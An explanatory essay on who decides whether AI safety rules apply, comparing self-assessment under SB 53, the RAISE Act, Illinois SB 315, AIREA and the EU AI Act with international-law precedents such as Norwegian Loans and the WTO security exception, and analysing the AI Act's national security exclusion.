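# Self-declared applicability in AI safety rules and who decides when a rule binds

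## What it means for a party to decide whether a rule applies to it

A law requires extra safeguards for any AI model whose dangerous abilities exceed a set level. A company tests its new model, rates it just below that level and releases it with ordinary safeguards. The company appears to have complied with the law, but the only evidence is its own rating.

Many AI safety rules bind a party only if some condition holds, and that party often judges for itself whether the condition holds. For example, a government agency might decide that a surveillance system serves national security and so falls outside a statute, or a company might decide that a model its engineers rely on every day is still in development. An applicability determination is a decision about whether a rule applies to a given party, system or use. It is a self-assessment when the party that the rule would bind makes the decision.

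Self-assessment is ordinary. Taxpayers work out for themselves whether they owe a tax, and no regulator has the staff to rule on every case in advance. The party concerned also usually knows the facts best. With AI, though, outsiders often cannot see the facts, and the harms that concern legislators are very large. California, New York and Illinois all define catastrophic risk as a risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

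### Scope and compliance

What a rule demands, whether it applies, and whether the party has obeyed it are separate questions that are easy to confuse. In the opening case, nobody disputes that the rule demands extra safeguards or that the company did not provide them. The dispute is about whether the rule applied, which is a matter of scope rather than compliance.

When a company accepts that a rule applies to it, a breach tends to leave evidence. For example, a developer may agree that it falls under California's frontier AI law, *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025). If it is large enough, it must publish a safety framework stating which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if a model has them. It must also post a report with each new model, send a state office regular summaries of the risks from its internal use of models, and report critical safety incidents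 within 15 days. If the developer cuts corners, somebody can compare these documents with its conduct or notice that one is missing. A developer that has concluded that the law does not cover it files none of them, so its lack of filings looks the same as that of the many companies that really are outside the law.

Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, trace the difficulty to the order in which regulators work. A regulator first establishes that an activity falls within its jurisdiction, then compels disclosure, then assesses compliance, then enforces. For a model that never leaves the company, jurisdiction depends on facts (training compute, capabilities, uses) that the regulator can compel the company to disclose only after establishing jurisdiction. Their clearest example is AIREA, a US Senate bill that would let the Department of Energy demand code, training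 data and model weights from every covered developer. The department cannot send a demand to a company it does not know is covered. Kwon and Casper argue that a company could run a very capable internal system for years in violation of the bill without being discovered, unless a whistleblower came forward or the company eventually released the system.

Heavy penalties do not solve the problem of detection. AIREA's fine would apply to a developer that fails to take part in the programme as well as one that releases a model without taking part, but somebody has to find the developer first. The problem is somewhat less severe for the states, because attorneys general can use their general powers to investigate companies before a filing arrives. But they need a reason to start looking, and a released model is far more likely to give them one than a model nobody outside the company has seen.

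Outsiders often have to estimate how much compute was used to train even a released model. In May 2026, the research group Epoch AI tracked three models, Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5, that were trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in the state laws. From these figures, the Washington think tank CSIS inferred in *Toward a Federal Framework* that the laws would in practice cover two companies, xAI and OpenAI. No model from Anthropic or Google is on the list, probably because those companies publish little about their training runs rather than because the runs were small.

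### Deciding first and deciding last

The party itself nearly always makes the first determination of whether a rule applies, because it must choose whether to file, test or hold back a model before any official has heard of it. The final determination is the one that stands if the two differ. A company whose decision a regulator can later reopen is in much the same position as a taxpayer, but if nobody can reopen the decision, compliance is close to optional.

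A self-judging rule makes the bound party's own view of whether the rule applies wholly or partly decisive, as some security clauses in treaties do. Good-faith review is a middle position in which a court or other reviewer checks whether the party held its view honestly and plausibly, without deciding the question afresh. Under third-party determination, someone other than the bound party makes the decision and has the authority to make it binding.

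SB 53 contains something close to good-faith review. It forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. A developer therefore does not break this ban if it announces, wrongly but honestly and on reasonable grounds, that its model is below the danger level. The exemption does not cover a developer's failure to comply with its own safety framework, which is a separate violation.

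A trigger is the fact that switches a duty on, and some triggers are much easier for outsiders to check than others. Accountants and tax authorities can see a company's revenue. Training compute is mostly known only to the developer, and SB 53 counts the compute a developer "intends to use" as well as what it has used. SB 53 also requires a developer's framework to describe how it reviews risks before it deploys a model or uses it "extensively internally". As Kwon and Casper point out, the statute never defines "extensively", so two careful lawyers could honestly disagree about whether the trigger has been met. Capability thresholds are the hardest to check because the developer writes them itself. These are the levels of a dangerous ability at which a safety framework requires stronger safeguards or a halt.

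California's SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the law's definitions every year, with the first recommendations due by 1 January 2027. The department must also consider whether parties other than the developer can verify who is covered. An earlier version of the bill would have let the Attorney General adjust by regulation which developers the law covered. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, legislators replaced that power with the yearly recommendations to address opponents' concerns.

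An exclusion is a clause that exempts a system or use from a rule that would otherwise cover it. New York's law, for instance, excludes accredited colleges and universities in the state to the extent that they do academic research on AI models. Whether a party relies on an exclusion or on a missing trigger can affect the burden of proof, which determines who loses if the evidence is inconclusive. A regulator who sues normally has to prove that the trigger occurred, while courts often expect a party that invokes an exclusion to prove that the exclusion applies.

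Legislators can shift the burden of proof, as they did for retaliation claims in SB 53. Once an employee shows that whistleblowing contributed to a dismissal, the developer must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. SB 53 has no comparable rule for disputes over whether a developer is covered. An attorney general who believes that a developer passed the compute threshold would have to prove it, largely from the developer's own records.

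### The laws and policies

Most of the instruments below measure a model by its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train it. The state laws use compute to define a frontier developer, roughly a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models. They add revenue to identify the large frontier developers.

**The EU AI Act.** The Act's duties for providers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots and coding agents, took effect on 2 August 2025. According to CSIS, basic duties on documentation and copyright start at 10²³ operations, and heavier duties on evaluation, risk, incidents and security start at 10²⁵. The European AI Office can also designate a smaller model for the heavier duties. The Commission gained its enforcement powers, including the power to obtain access to models for evaluation, on 2 August 2026, according to the law firm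 Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *Article 101* page. Amendments postponed the Act's separate rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

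The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models, published on 10 July 2025, is a voluntary document that sets out how signatories will meet their duties under the EU AI Act. Signatories can define their own risk tiers and criteria for acceptable risk, but Kwon and Casper stress that the Code does not let them decide whether a model falls under the Act.

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. It covers developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Its main duties apply to large developers, meaning those whose revenue, including affiliates' revenue, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. The smaller developers it covers must also publish reports on new models and report incidents, but the penalty clause applies only to large developers. The maximum penalty is $1 million per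 violation, and only the Attorney General can sue for it.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 and its final version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) treats its scope as identical to that of California's SB 53 apart from a few qualifiers, such as a required link to New York State. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, sets a maximum penalty of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Large developers must also file a disclosure statement with a new state office, which can charge them $1,000 for each day they fail to file.

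Governor JB Pritzker signed **Illinois SB 315** on 6 July 2026, making Illinois the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Illinois General Assembly), as enacted, has the same compute and revenue triggers as the other two states' laws and the same maximum penalties as New York's. Disclosure statements are required from 1 January 2027, and safety frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028. The auditor examines compliance, but a developer that does not count itself as large will not hire an auditor.

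Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (AIREA), in the U.S. Congress on 29 September 2025. It would cover any developer, whatever its revenue, of a system trained with more than 10²⁶ operations for use in interstate or foreign commerce. It would set a minimum fine of $1 million a day and no maximum. Representative Jay Obernolte's newer House proposal, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would add revenue and spending tests, defining a large developer as one with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years. The proposal would let officials raise its thresholds by regulation, but not lower them.

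Leading developers were publishing voluntary safety frameworks before any of the state laws existed, and in May 2024 a group of them, 20 by CSIS's count, signed the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments. No regulator can fine a company merely for departing from a voluntary promise. The three states changed that for large developers by making it a punishable violation to fail to comply with their own frameworks, but they let each developer choose its thresholds.

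### Three forms of self-assessment

Self-assessment of scope, in which a party decides whether a rule applies to it, takes three main forms in AI safety rules. One concerns internal deployment, in which a company uses a model it built but doesn't give outsiders access to it.

| Ground for saying a rule does not apply | Who decides first | Who can overrule | What outsiders see |
|---|---|---|---|
| National security: the system serves defence or security | The state body that uses the system, or its supplier | A court, if somebody brings a case; how closely it will look is open to dispute | Usually nothing |
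| Internal use: the model has not left the company | The developer | In the three states, a court, if the attorney general sues; in the EU, the Commission, subject to the courts | The public sees little before release; state officials get confidential risk summaries |
| Capability threshold: the model is below the danger level | The developer, by a threshold it usually set itself | As for internal use where a law applies; nobody outside the company where the framework is purely voluntary | The published framework and, at release, a summary of the assessments |

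Of these grounds, a national security exclusion can exempt a system from a whole statute. The EU AI Act, for example, does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Internal use exempts a developer from only part of a statute. The state laws define "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so a developer does not have to publish the public report until it releases the model, but it must submit the confidential summaries either way.

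A low danger rating exempts a developer from even less. A large developer in California is subject to SB 53 whatever rating it assigns, and the rating determines only whether the stronger safeguards in its own framework apply. The regulator can therefore identify the company and read its framework, which gives an outsider a starting point that an unannounced security exclusion does not. But the developer also chose the threshold and ran the tests, so an official who doubts the rating has to argue about both.

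## Whether a duty still binds when the duty-holder decides its scope

Lawyers have long argued about whether a rule binds a party that has the final say on its scope, even though that party may be honest and correct when it decides the rule does not apply. The argument is most fully developed in international law, because governments often promise to accept a court's authority, or to keep trade open, while reserving the right to decide when the promise applies.

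### The sceptical argument

The argument has two premises and a conclusion.

1. A duty constrains a party only if it can apply when that party would rather it did not.
2. If the party's own word settles whether the duty applies, the duty never applies against the party's wishes.
3. A duty whose scope the party alone decides therefore does not constrain it, and is a duty only in name.

Contract lawyers call a promise illusory when the person making it can decide whether it binds. A merchant who promises to buy a hundred barrels of oil "if I decide that I want them" has promised nothing, because he can refuse the oil without breaking his word. *Separate Opinion of Judge Sir Hersch Lauterpacht* (1957) cited American and French law to this effect. The French Civil Code of the time voided any obligation that rested on a "potestative condition", one that the debtor could fulfil or defeat at will.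 French courts even refused to enforce a contract to buy goods at a price that the parties would agree later.

A second source is the maxim *nemo iudex in sua causa*, which means that no one should be judge in their own case. In *Contra Nemo Iudex in Sua Causa*, Vermeule (2012) traces its classic statement to the Codex of the Roman emperor Justinian and identifies *Dr. Bonham's Case* of 1610 as its leading English precedent. In that case, the judge Edward Coke objected that a college of physicians, which could fine and imprison unlicensed doctors, was acting as both judge and party. Thomas Hobbes later wrote that an arbitrator who stands to gain from the result has taken a bribe, though an unavoidable one, and that nobody has to trust him.

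The maxim supports an objection about bias, which other safeguards might reduce. The illusory promise raises a separate, logical problem, since even a perfectly honest merchant who makes one has committed himself to nothing.

### The Connally reservation and Norwegian Loans

States can agree in advance to let other states sue them at the International Court of Justice (ICJ). When the US Senate approved such an acceptance in 1946, it excluded disputes over matters essentially within US domestic jurisdiction. Senator Tom Connally had the words "as determined by the United States of America" added to the exclusion. LeGro, who taught at the US Army War College, records that President Truman filed the declaration with those words about a month later. Several other countries adopted similar wording. France, for example, excluded matters essentially within its national jurisdiction "as understood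 by the Government of the French Republic".

France then sued Norway on behalf of French holders of Norwegian bonds, who wanted repayment in gold. Norway relied on legislation that had suspended the gold clause. Norway had no self-judging reservation of its own, but acceptances are reciprocal, so a defendant can use the reservations of the state that sues it. Norway's main objections were that the dispute concerned only Norwegian law and that the bondholders had not tried the Norwegian courts first. It invoked France's reservation only as a fallback.

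In 1957 the Court dismissed France's case solely on the wording of France's own escape clause. As *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Basdevant* described the ruling, Norway's statement that the matter was domestic was enough to end the Court's jurisdiction.

Lauterpacht agreed that the Court could not hear the case, but he went further and thought the whole French acceptance was void. Part of his reasoning was specific to the Court, whose Statute gives it the power to settle disputes about its own jurisdiction. His more general argument was that France had accepted an obligation only so far as France considered that it had, and "this means that it has undertaken no obligation". He regarded the acceptance as a statement of political purpose rather than a legal instrument.

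The breadth of the exclusion also mattered to him. Nearly everything a state does takes place on its territory or under its laws, so a government can call almost any dispute "essentially" domestic without obvious bad faith. *Connally Reservation Revisited and Hopefully Contained* criticises one example, the suggestion that the United States could classify its use of irritant and anti-plant chemicals in warfare as a domestic matter. A self-judging clause on a narrow, well-defined subject would leave much more of the obligation in force.

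Lauterpacht was writing only for himself, not for the Court. The majority applied the French wording without deciding whether it was valid, and no later judgment of the Court has adopted his view.

### Duties without a judge

One objection to the first premise is that many duties have no enforcer. Most treaties bind states even though no court has compulsory power to interpret them. Lauterpacht replied that under an ordinary treaty, neither side has to accept the other's reading. If one state says the treaty does not cover its conduct, the other can call this a breach and respond. Under a self-judging clause, the other state has agreed beforehand to accept the first state's reading. The premise still holds, because a duty can apply against a party's wishes even when nobody can force it to comply.

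A more practical objection is that reputation restrains governments even where law does not. The governments that wrote these reservations made this argument themselves, citing public opinion and their prestige. The American record gives them some support. When Switzerland sued over the assets of the company Interhandel, the United States invoked the Connally wording for the sale of the assets but not for their original seizure. It stressed that limit repeatedly, according to the *Dissenting Opinion of Sir Hersch Lauterpacht*. When Nicaragua sued the United States in the 1980s, a dissenting judge at the ICJ (1984) noted that the Connally wording might make the American acceptance itself invalid, but that the United States had not invoked it. The United States gave up fairly little by this restraint, though, since it had other grounds for contesting jurisdiction.

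Lauterpacht thought that governments felt no embarrassment about invoking their reservations and had every legal right to do so. Even if he underrated concern for reputation, it can restrain a party only when others can see the claim. A government invokes a reservation at the ICJ publicly, in front of its opponent, whereas a company can conclude, without telling anyone, that an AI law does not cover it.

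### Wishes and honest beliefs

The second premise equates what a party wants with what it believes. A clause that depends on what a state "considers" or "understands" requires a judgement, and a state can honestly judge that a rule it dislikes applies to it. The merchant who promises to pay "if I judge the oil to be sound" has promised something, because he breaks his word if he rejects oil he knows is good. On this view, the self-judging clause has content because the party has a duty to judge in good faith.

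Lauterpacht had taken this position in a 1953 report on the law of treaties, but he withdrew it in *Norwegian Loans*. He now argued that good faith is a meaningful legal obligation only if someone impartial may find that a party lacked it, and that the French wording denied the Court that power. He also doubted that a court could keep the check limited. To tell a dishonest view from a mistaken one, judges must know how mistaken it is, so they have to consider the merits of the dispute.

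His reply depends on reading the clause as preventing any review by a court. Schill and Briese (2009) distinguish that reading from another, in which the court keeps its jurisdiction and the clause only changes how strictly it reviews the decision. They compare this second reading to the way national courts review officials' discretionary decisions. International tribunals have since tended towards the second reading.

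The ICJ did so in *Certain Questions of Mutual Assistance in Criminal Matters* (2008), usually called *Djibouti v. France*. Djibouti had asked for a French investigation file on the death of Bernard Borrel, a French judge who died in Djibouti. A 1986 treaty required each country to give the other such help, but allowed it to refuse if it considered that helping was likely to harm its sovereignty, security, public order or other essential interests. France refused. One reason the investigating judge gave was that the file contained information and witness statements from another case in progress.

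According to a case summary published by IHRDA, an African human rights institute, the Court examined whether France had used its discretion in good faith and accepted that the reasons fell within the exception. *Declaration of Judge Keith* considers whether France used the power for the purpose for which the treaty gave it, without acting on improper motives or irrelevant factors. That test leaves a state a wide choice but still allows a judge to find a breach.

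France did lose on one point, because the treaty separately required reasons for any refusal and France had given Djibouti none. In a passage that the International Law Observer quotes, the Court explained that giving reasons lets the refusing state show its good faith and may help the other state change its request to avoid the obstacle. A duty to give reasons thus constrains a party even when the decision remains its own. However, the Court treated its finding of a breach as sufficient satisfaction and did not order France to send even an edited file.

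Lauterpacht objected to a clause that took the decision away from the judge. *Djibouti v. France* does not refute him, because France had agreed to let the Court hear the case.

### How a trade panel divided a security clause

The World Trade Organization (WTO) faced a clause much closer to the one in *Norwegian Loans*. Article XXI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) lets a state take action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests, provided the action relates to nuclear materials, relates to arms and military supplies, or takes place in time of "war or other emergency in international relations".

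From 2014, Russia restricted or banned the transit of various Ukrainian goods across its territory to Kazakhstan and other countries. Ukraine complained to the WTO. According to the panel report (WTO, 2019), Russia offered no defence on the substance and asked the panel only to record that it had invoked Article XXI. The United States, as a third party, argued that there were no legal criteria for judging a state's view of its own security.

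The panel rejected both positions and divided the clause into parts that a panel decides and parts that the state decides. *International Trade Law Through the Cases* (Weiler, Arato and colleagues, 2025) reprints the panel's reasoning.

| Question | Who decides | Result for Russia |
|---|---|---|
| Was there a war or other emergency in international relations? | The panel, on the facts | Yes; the UN General Assembly had recognised an armed conflict |
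| Did the state act during the emergency? | The panel, on the facts | Yes |
| What are the state's essential security interests? | The state, in good faith; it must describe them well enough to show that they are genuine | "Minimally satisfactory" |
| Could the measures protect those interests? | The state, unless the link is implausible | Not implausible |
| Were the measures necessary? | The state alone | No review |

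The panel reasoned that the three listed situations exist to limit the state's discretion, which they could not do if the state also decided whether they had occurred. Reading the clause otherwise would make it a "potestative condition", the French concept Lauterpacht had used. The drafting history also supported the panel's reading. In 1947 the American delegate had warned that an exception for anything relating to a member's security interests "would permit anything under the sun".

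The further an emergency is from armed conflict, the more specifically a state must describe the security interests it is protecting. A state at war needs to explain little. The requirement is meant to catch governments that relabel ordinary trade interests as security interests.

Russia won with very little effort. It described the emergency partly through "hypothetical" questions, saying it could not disclose certain information. Crivelli and Pinchis-Paulsen, in *Separating the Political from the Economic*, found obvious economic motives for the restrictions and questioned whether Russia had applied them in good faith. Some of the measures began on 1 January 2016, the day Ukraine and the EU began provisionally applying their free-trade agreement. The plausibility test did not require the panel to weigh economic motives against security ones, so a measure that served both could pass.

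A claim can still fail the test. In 2020 a second panel applied it to a dispute between Qatar and Saudi Arabia, under an identically worded clause in the WTO's intellectual property agreement. Saudi Arabia had broken off relations with Qatar, citing terrorism and extremism. Its measures kept beIN, a Qatari sports broadcaster, from hiring Saudi lawyers, and it declined to prosecute beoutQ, a service that pirated beIN's channels. The panel accepted the security defence for the obstacles to hiring lawyers but rejected it for the failure to prosecute. Weiler and colleagues show that Brazil had told the panel it could not see how letting a copyright pirate operate would protect any country's security.

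The United States never accepted this approach. When WTO members adopted the Russian report in April 2019, the American representative said that each member could judge for itself what its security required, and that this had been the US position for over 70 years. The representative also complained that the panel had made Russia's case for it. That criticism has some merit, since a reviewer who supplies a government's missing reasons gives the next government little incentive to provide its own.

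Later panels ruled against the United States itself, including in a complaint over origin marking for goods from Hong Kong. According to the Hinrich Foundation's *Testing the limits of WTO security exceptions*, the United States appealed the adverse reports "into the void" in early 2023. The WTO's Appellate Body had no members left to hear an appeal, so the reports could not take effect. Akin Gump's *The Conundrum of the Essential Security Exception* notes that every panel to consider the matter, and most member states, disagree with the American position. In practice, the United States has still kept the final decision for itself.

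### The case for letting the party decide

In many settings, though, self-assessment is the better arrangement, and Vermeule gives the fullest defence of it. He calls the *nemo iudex* maxim a "misleading half-truth". Legislators set their own salaries, judges rule on motions to remove them for bias, and agencies decide cases they have brought. He does not regard these as regrettable exceptions, because impartiality is one good among several and designers of institutions often have reason to give some of it up.

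The most obvious reason to let duty-holders decide a rule's scope is their knowledge. People with a stake in a decision have the strongest incentive to learn the facts, and much of what they know is hard to pass on to an outsider. Keeping reviewers ignorant can make them more impartial, as with jurors, but it also makes them less qualified to decide technical questions. The US Supreme Court accepted a version of this argument in 1975, when it allowed a state medical board to investigate doctors and then judge them. It reasoned that a ban on combining the two roles would invalidate too many procedures that worked well.

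Speed matters too, because a party that must wait for permission may miss the period when acting would have helped. Vermeule cites Alexander Hamilton's defence of the president's power to pardon traitors. Hamilton argued that a well-timed offer might end a rebellion, but that the chance could pass while the legislature assembled.

Secrecy is a harder objection for supporters of outside review to answer. Article XXI also lets a state withhold information if it considers disclosure contrary to its essential security interests. The panel in the Russian case could rule without Russia's secrets because the conflict was public knowledge. Even an honest state facing a hidden threat would have to choose between revealing its evidence and losing its defence.

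Review also costs money. Vermeule observes that players in local tennis tournaments call the lines on their own side of the net until the final rounds, because referees for every match would cost too much. Most calls are easy, so paying someone to confirm them would be a waste.

An outside body that decides when a duty applies may be no more neutral than the party bound by it. Someone always makes the final decision, and whoever does so judges the scope of their own authority. An outside body can also use its power over another's decisions for its own ends. The framers of the US Constitution let members of Congress set their own pay partly because they feared that the states would control the members if the states set it.

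Without the option of a self-judging commitment, some governments may make no commitment at all. Lauterpacht noted that India and South Africa had cancelled earlier acceptances of the Court's jurisdiction to add the self-judging wording. Governments that care so much about the clause would probably not sign without it. Lauterpacht answered that such governments gain the prestige of accepting the Court while surrendering nothing, and that their example spreads because reciprocity gives every opponent the same escape. The disagreement depends on whether weak commitments tend to grow into stronger ones or replace them.

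Vermeule recommends "substitute protections", which leave the decision with the same decision-maker but reduce the danger of self-judgment in some other way. Each house of Congress may expel its own members, for example, but only by a two-thirds vote. Fines for false declarations could serve a similar purpose.

Many of his examples also include a check on self-interest that AI rules may lack. Each tennis player calls one side of the court, so a player who cheats can expect the same in return. Even so, he thinks that calls become more self-serving as the match nears its end. Congressional salaries are public, and one framer worried that members would pay themselves too little. When a developer privately decides that a model falls outside a rule, no opposing party makes the next decision.

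### Four steps from self-judgment to outside decision

Arrangements for deciding scope fall on a scale, according to how much weight the party's own view carries.

1. **Conclusive self-judgment.** The party's view settles the matter. The French reservation worked this way once the Court had accepted Norway's word, and so does a purely voluntary safety framework.
2. **Good-faith review.** An honest and plausible view stands even if it is mistaken. The ICJ took this approach in *Djibouti v. France*, and SB 53's good-faith exemption is similar.
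3. **Full review afterwards.** The party acts on its own view, and a reviewer may later decide the question afresh. The WTO panel treated the existence of an emergency this way, and a court would do the same in a dispute over California's compute threshold.
4. **Prior decision by another.** Somebody else decides before the party can rely on its own answer. The European AI Office's power to designate smaller models comes close to this.

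A single rule can fall on several steps, as Article XXI does. The sceptical argument succeeds completely only at the first step. At the second, the duty constrains any party that cannot give an honest and plausible reason for escaping it, though there may be few such parties if the exclusion is broad. The third and fourth steps constrain parties more, but give up some of the speed, secrecy and economy that make self-assessment attractive.

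A rule's place on the scale also depends on whether review can happen. The United States, for example, stayed at the first step by appealing to a body that could not convene.

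## National security exclusions and who may invoke them

The EU AI Act's national security exclusion has no self-judging language like that in GATT Article XXI, so its text leaves a court free to decide for itself whether a system qualifies. But a court can review only claims brought before it, and a state can rely on the exclusion without having to tell anyone.

### What Article 2(3) excludes

Article 2(3) of the European Union's *EU AI Act* (2024) begins by stating that the Act does not apply to areas outside EU law and does not affect member states' competences over national security, whatever kind of body a state entrusts with the work. This clause restates a limit on the EU's authority and does not identify any particular AI system.

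The main clause exempts AI systems from the Act "where and in so far" as they are supplied or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". A final clause also exempts systems that are not supplied in the EU but whose output is used there exclusively for those purposes. An example would be a system that a foreign company runs on its own servers to analyse satellite images, sending the results to a European army.

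The word "exclusively" rules out mixed purposes. "In so far" ties the exclusion to a use rather than a product, so the Act can cover software when a police force runs it but not when an intelligence service does. The exclusion applies regardless of the type of entity, so a private contractor working for an intelligence service can also benefit from it. *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, published in February 2025, confirm that the exclusion depends on the purpose of the use, not the identity of the user. On that logic, an army that used AI to screen applicants for civilian office jobs could not escape the Act merely because it is an army.

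Legislators explained the military and national security exclusions in *Recital 24* of the European Union's AI Act. They considered public international law the more appropriate framework for military uses. They excluded national security uses because the EU treaties leave national security to the member states, and because of the security services' operational needs and existing national rules.

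Under the recital, the Act also applies when a military or intelligence system is later used, even temporarily, for civilian, humanitarian, police or public security purposes, and whoever uses it that way must make it comply. A supplier that sells a system for both excluded and ordinary purposes must make it comply from the start. The Act does not apply when an intelligence service uses a product built for the police for national security purposes.

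In *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems Not Covered by the AI Regulation* (2025), Constantino and van der Linden doubt that these rules will work in practice and ask what guarantees that anyone who repurposes a military system will meet the Act's requirements. Article 2(3) provides no such guarantee. A body that relies on it does not have to notify a regulator, register the system, record its reasons or inform the people affected.

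### How the Court of Justice treats security claims

The EU's highest court has repeatedly refused to let a state decide alone whether a security exclusion applies. It explained why most fully in a dispute over asylum seekers. In 2015 EU governments adopted schemes to move people from Greece and Italy to other member states, including a mandatory one for 120,000 people. Poland offered 100 places but filled none, and Hungary never offered any. Both relied on Article 72 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which preserves states' responsibility for law and order and internal security.

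Poland argued that a state could set the scheme aside whenever it saw a risk, even a potential one, and had to show only that the risk was plausible. This was close to the good-faith review that trade panels apply to security interests. The Court of Justice of the EU rejected the argument in *Commission v Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic* (2020). It read Article 72 strictly and required the state to prove that it needed the exception. The Court added that a member state cannot determine the scope of its security requirements without any control by EU institutions.

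The Court still left governments wide discretion to judge whether a particular asylum seeker was dangerous, provided they had consistent, objective and specific evidence about that person. They could not refuse everyone as a general precaution. The ruling came in April 2020, too late to change much, because the schemes had expired in September 2017.

Later that year the Court applied the same approach to surveillance. *La Quadrature du Net* concerned laws requiring telecoms companies to retain data about customers' communications, and the Court of Justice of the EU's *Judgments in Case C-623/17, Privacy International* (2020) concerned a British scheme for passing such data to the intelligence services in bulk. Governments argued that EU law did not cover these measures because they served national security. The Court held that a state's security purpose alone cannot make EU law inapplicable,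 though it still allowed stronger measures against a serious threat.

### Whether the Act conflicts with the case law

In *The AI Act National Security Exception* (Verfassungsblog, 2024), Plixavra Vogiatzoglou argues that the exclusion contradicts these rulings. In *La Quadrature du Net*, the Court distinguished what a state does itself from what it makes private companies do, and held that EU law governs the companies even when the purpose is national security. The AI Act's exclusion does not make that distinction and covers every type of entity. Vogiatzoglou treats the case law as part of the EU's primary law, which overrides ordinary legislation such as the Act.

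Under Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, national security remains the sole responsibility of each member state, but the Court has never accepted that this removes a subject from EU law whenever a state mentions security. In the asylum case, it found nothing to show that Poland and Hungary could protect their essential functions only by disregarding the scheme. Constantino and van der Linden infer that the Treaty did not require the AI Act to exclude national security, contrary to the usual argument that the exclusion respects an existing limit on EU power.

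Even if they are right, legislators may choose to regulate less than the treaties allow. The wording of the Court's judgment also helps the Act's defenders. The Court was interpreting a privacy directive with a narrow exclusion, which it contrasted with an older data protection law that had excluded security-related processing "regardless of the person carrying out those operations". Under the older law, it had accepted that airlines' transfers of passenger data to foreign authorities fell outside the rules. The AI Act uses almost the same broad wording as the older law, so the argument about private companies is probably the weaker part of Vogiatzoglou's case.

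The rule about who decides is harder to avoid, because even a broad exclusion depends on the meaning of "national security" and "exclusively", which are questions of EU law. The Court defines national security as protection of the state's essential functions and society's fundamental interests, including against terrorism. It treats threats to national security as more serious and specific than the general risk of disorder or serious crime, which belongs to public security. The Commission notes that road safety and the administration of justice do not qualify as national security. If a dispute over Article 2(3) reached the Court, the state would probably have to prove that its use of AI fell within the Court's definition.

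National governments may resist the Court of Justice's control over what "national security" means. Groussot and Petursson (2024) describe a continuing battle between that court and national courts over who has the final say. After *La Quadrature du Net*, the French government urged its highest administrative court to find that the EU judges had exceeded their powers, but the court declined to go that far.

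Excluded systems also remain subject to other laws. Vogiatzoglou points out that EU data protection law exempts only purely governmental security work, so it can still apply when a security service obtains personal data from a telecoms company or the police. According to *National Security and New Forms of Surveillance*, it is less clear how far EU law applies when governments buy surveillance tools from private firms.

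### A police force buys a face-recognition system

A border police force might buy a commercial face-recognition system, connect it to the cameras in a railway station and call the project national security. That label would be valuable because the Act bans police from using live face recognition to identify people in public spaces, except to search for particular victims, prevent specific threats such as terrorist attacks, or find suspects in certain offences. Even then, police must follow authorisation procedures. From December 2027, the Act's duties for high-risk systems will also apply.

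The supplier cannot rely on the national security label if it sells the same product to ordinary police forces, because the system then has mixed purposes. It could build a separate version for security services, but Vogiatzoglou doubts that this would be profitable. The Act defines law enforcement to include preventing threats to public security, so a police force that checks travellers for stolen passports or outstanding warrants is doing law enforcement, even if the force calls it national security.

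Terrorism is the difficult case because the Court's definition of national security includes it, yet the Act explicitly allows police to use live face recognition against a terrorist threat. That exception would be pointless if all counterterrorism fell outside the Act. The more natural reading is that police preventing an attack must follow the Act, while an intelligence service gathering information about the same group need not. If the two share cameras in a joint team, whether the Act applies depends on whose purpose each search serves, which only the team's own records would show.

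| Use of face recognition | Does the Act apply? |
|---|---|
| An intelligence service, or its contractor, gathers intelligence with live cameras | No |
| A company sells one system to both police and intelligence services | Yes, to the company |
| Police look for criminal suspects | Yes |
| The EU agencies Frontex (borders) and Europol (policing) use it in their work | Yes |
| Police borrow an intelligence service's system to monitor a march | Yes, for that use |
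| An intelligence service uses a police product to gather intelligence | No, for that use |

A police force may not need the national security exclusion. Statewatch's *Automating Authority* lists other exceptions for police and border agencies, including one that exempts large EU databases until 2030. Senior police officers lobbied for such exceptions through an informal group, which brought about "important changes" in governments' negotiating position, according to a document Statewatch obtained.

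Prabu and Wisniak (2026) report in *When National Security Becomes a Shield for Evading AI Accountability* that Hungary criminalised participation in Pride events in 2025 and used face recognition on protesters. Both work with the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, which has asked the Commission to bring proceedings against Hungary. They wrote in February 2026 that Hungary had not invoked the national security exclusion but easily could.

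Such a defence would be weak. Hungary would have to show that a march threatened the essential functions of the state, and under the Act, identifying people who commit an offence by attending is law enforcement. A better defence might be that the police compared photographs afterwards, since the ban covers only "real-time" identification. That term includes short delays, to prevent evasion, but the police would again be the first to decide whether a delay was short enough to count. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, no authority had announced any enforcement action under the Act's bans a year after they took effect.

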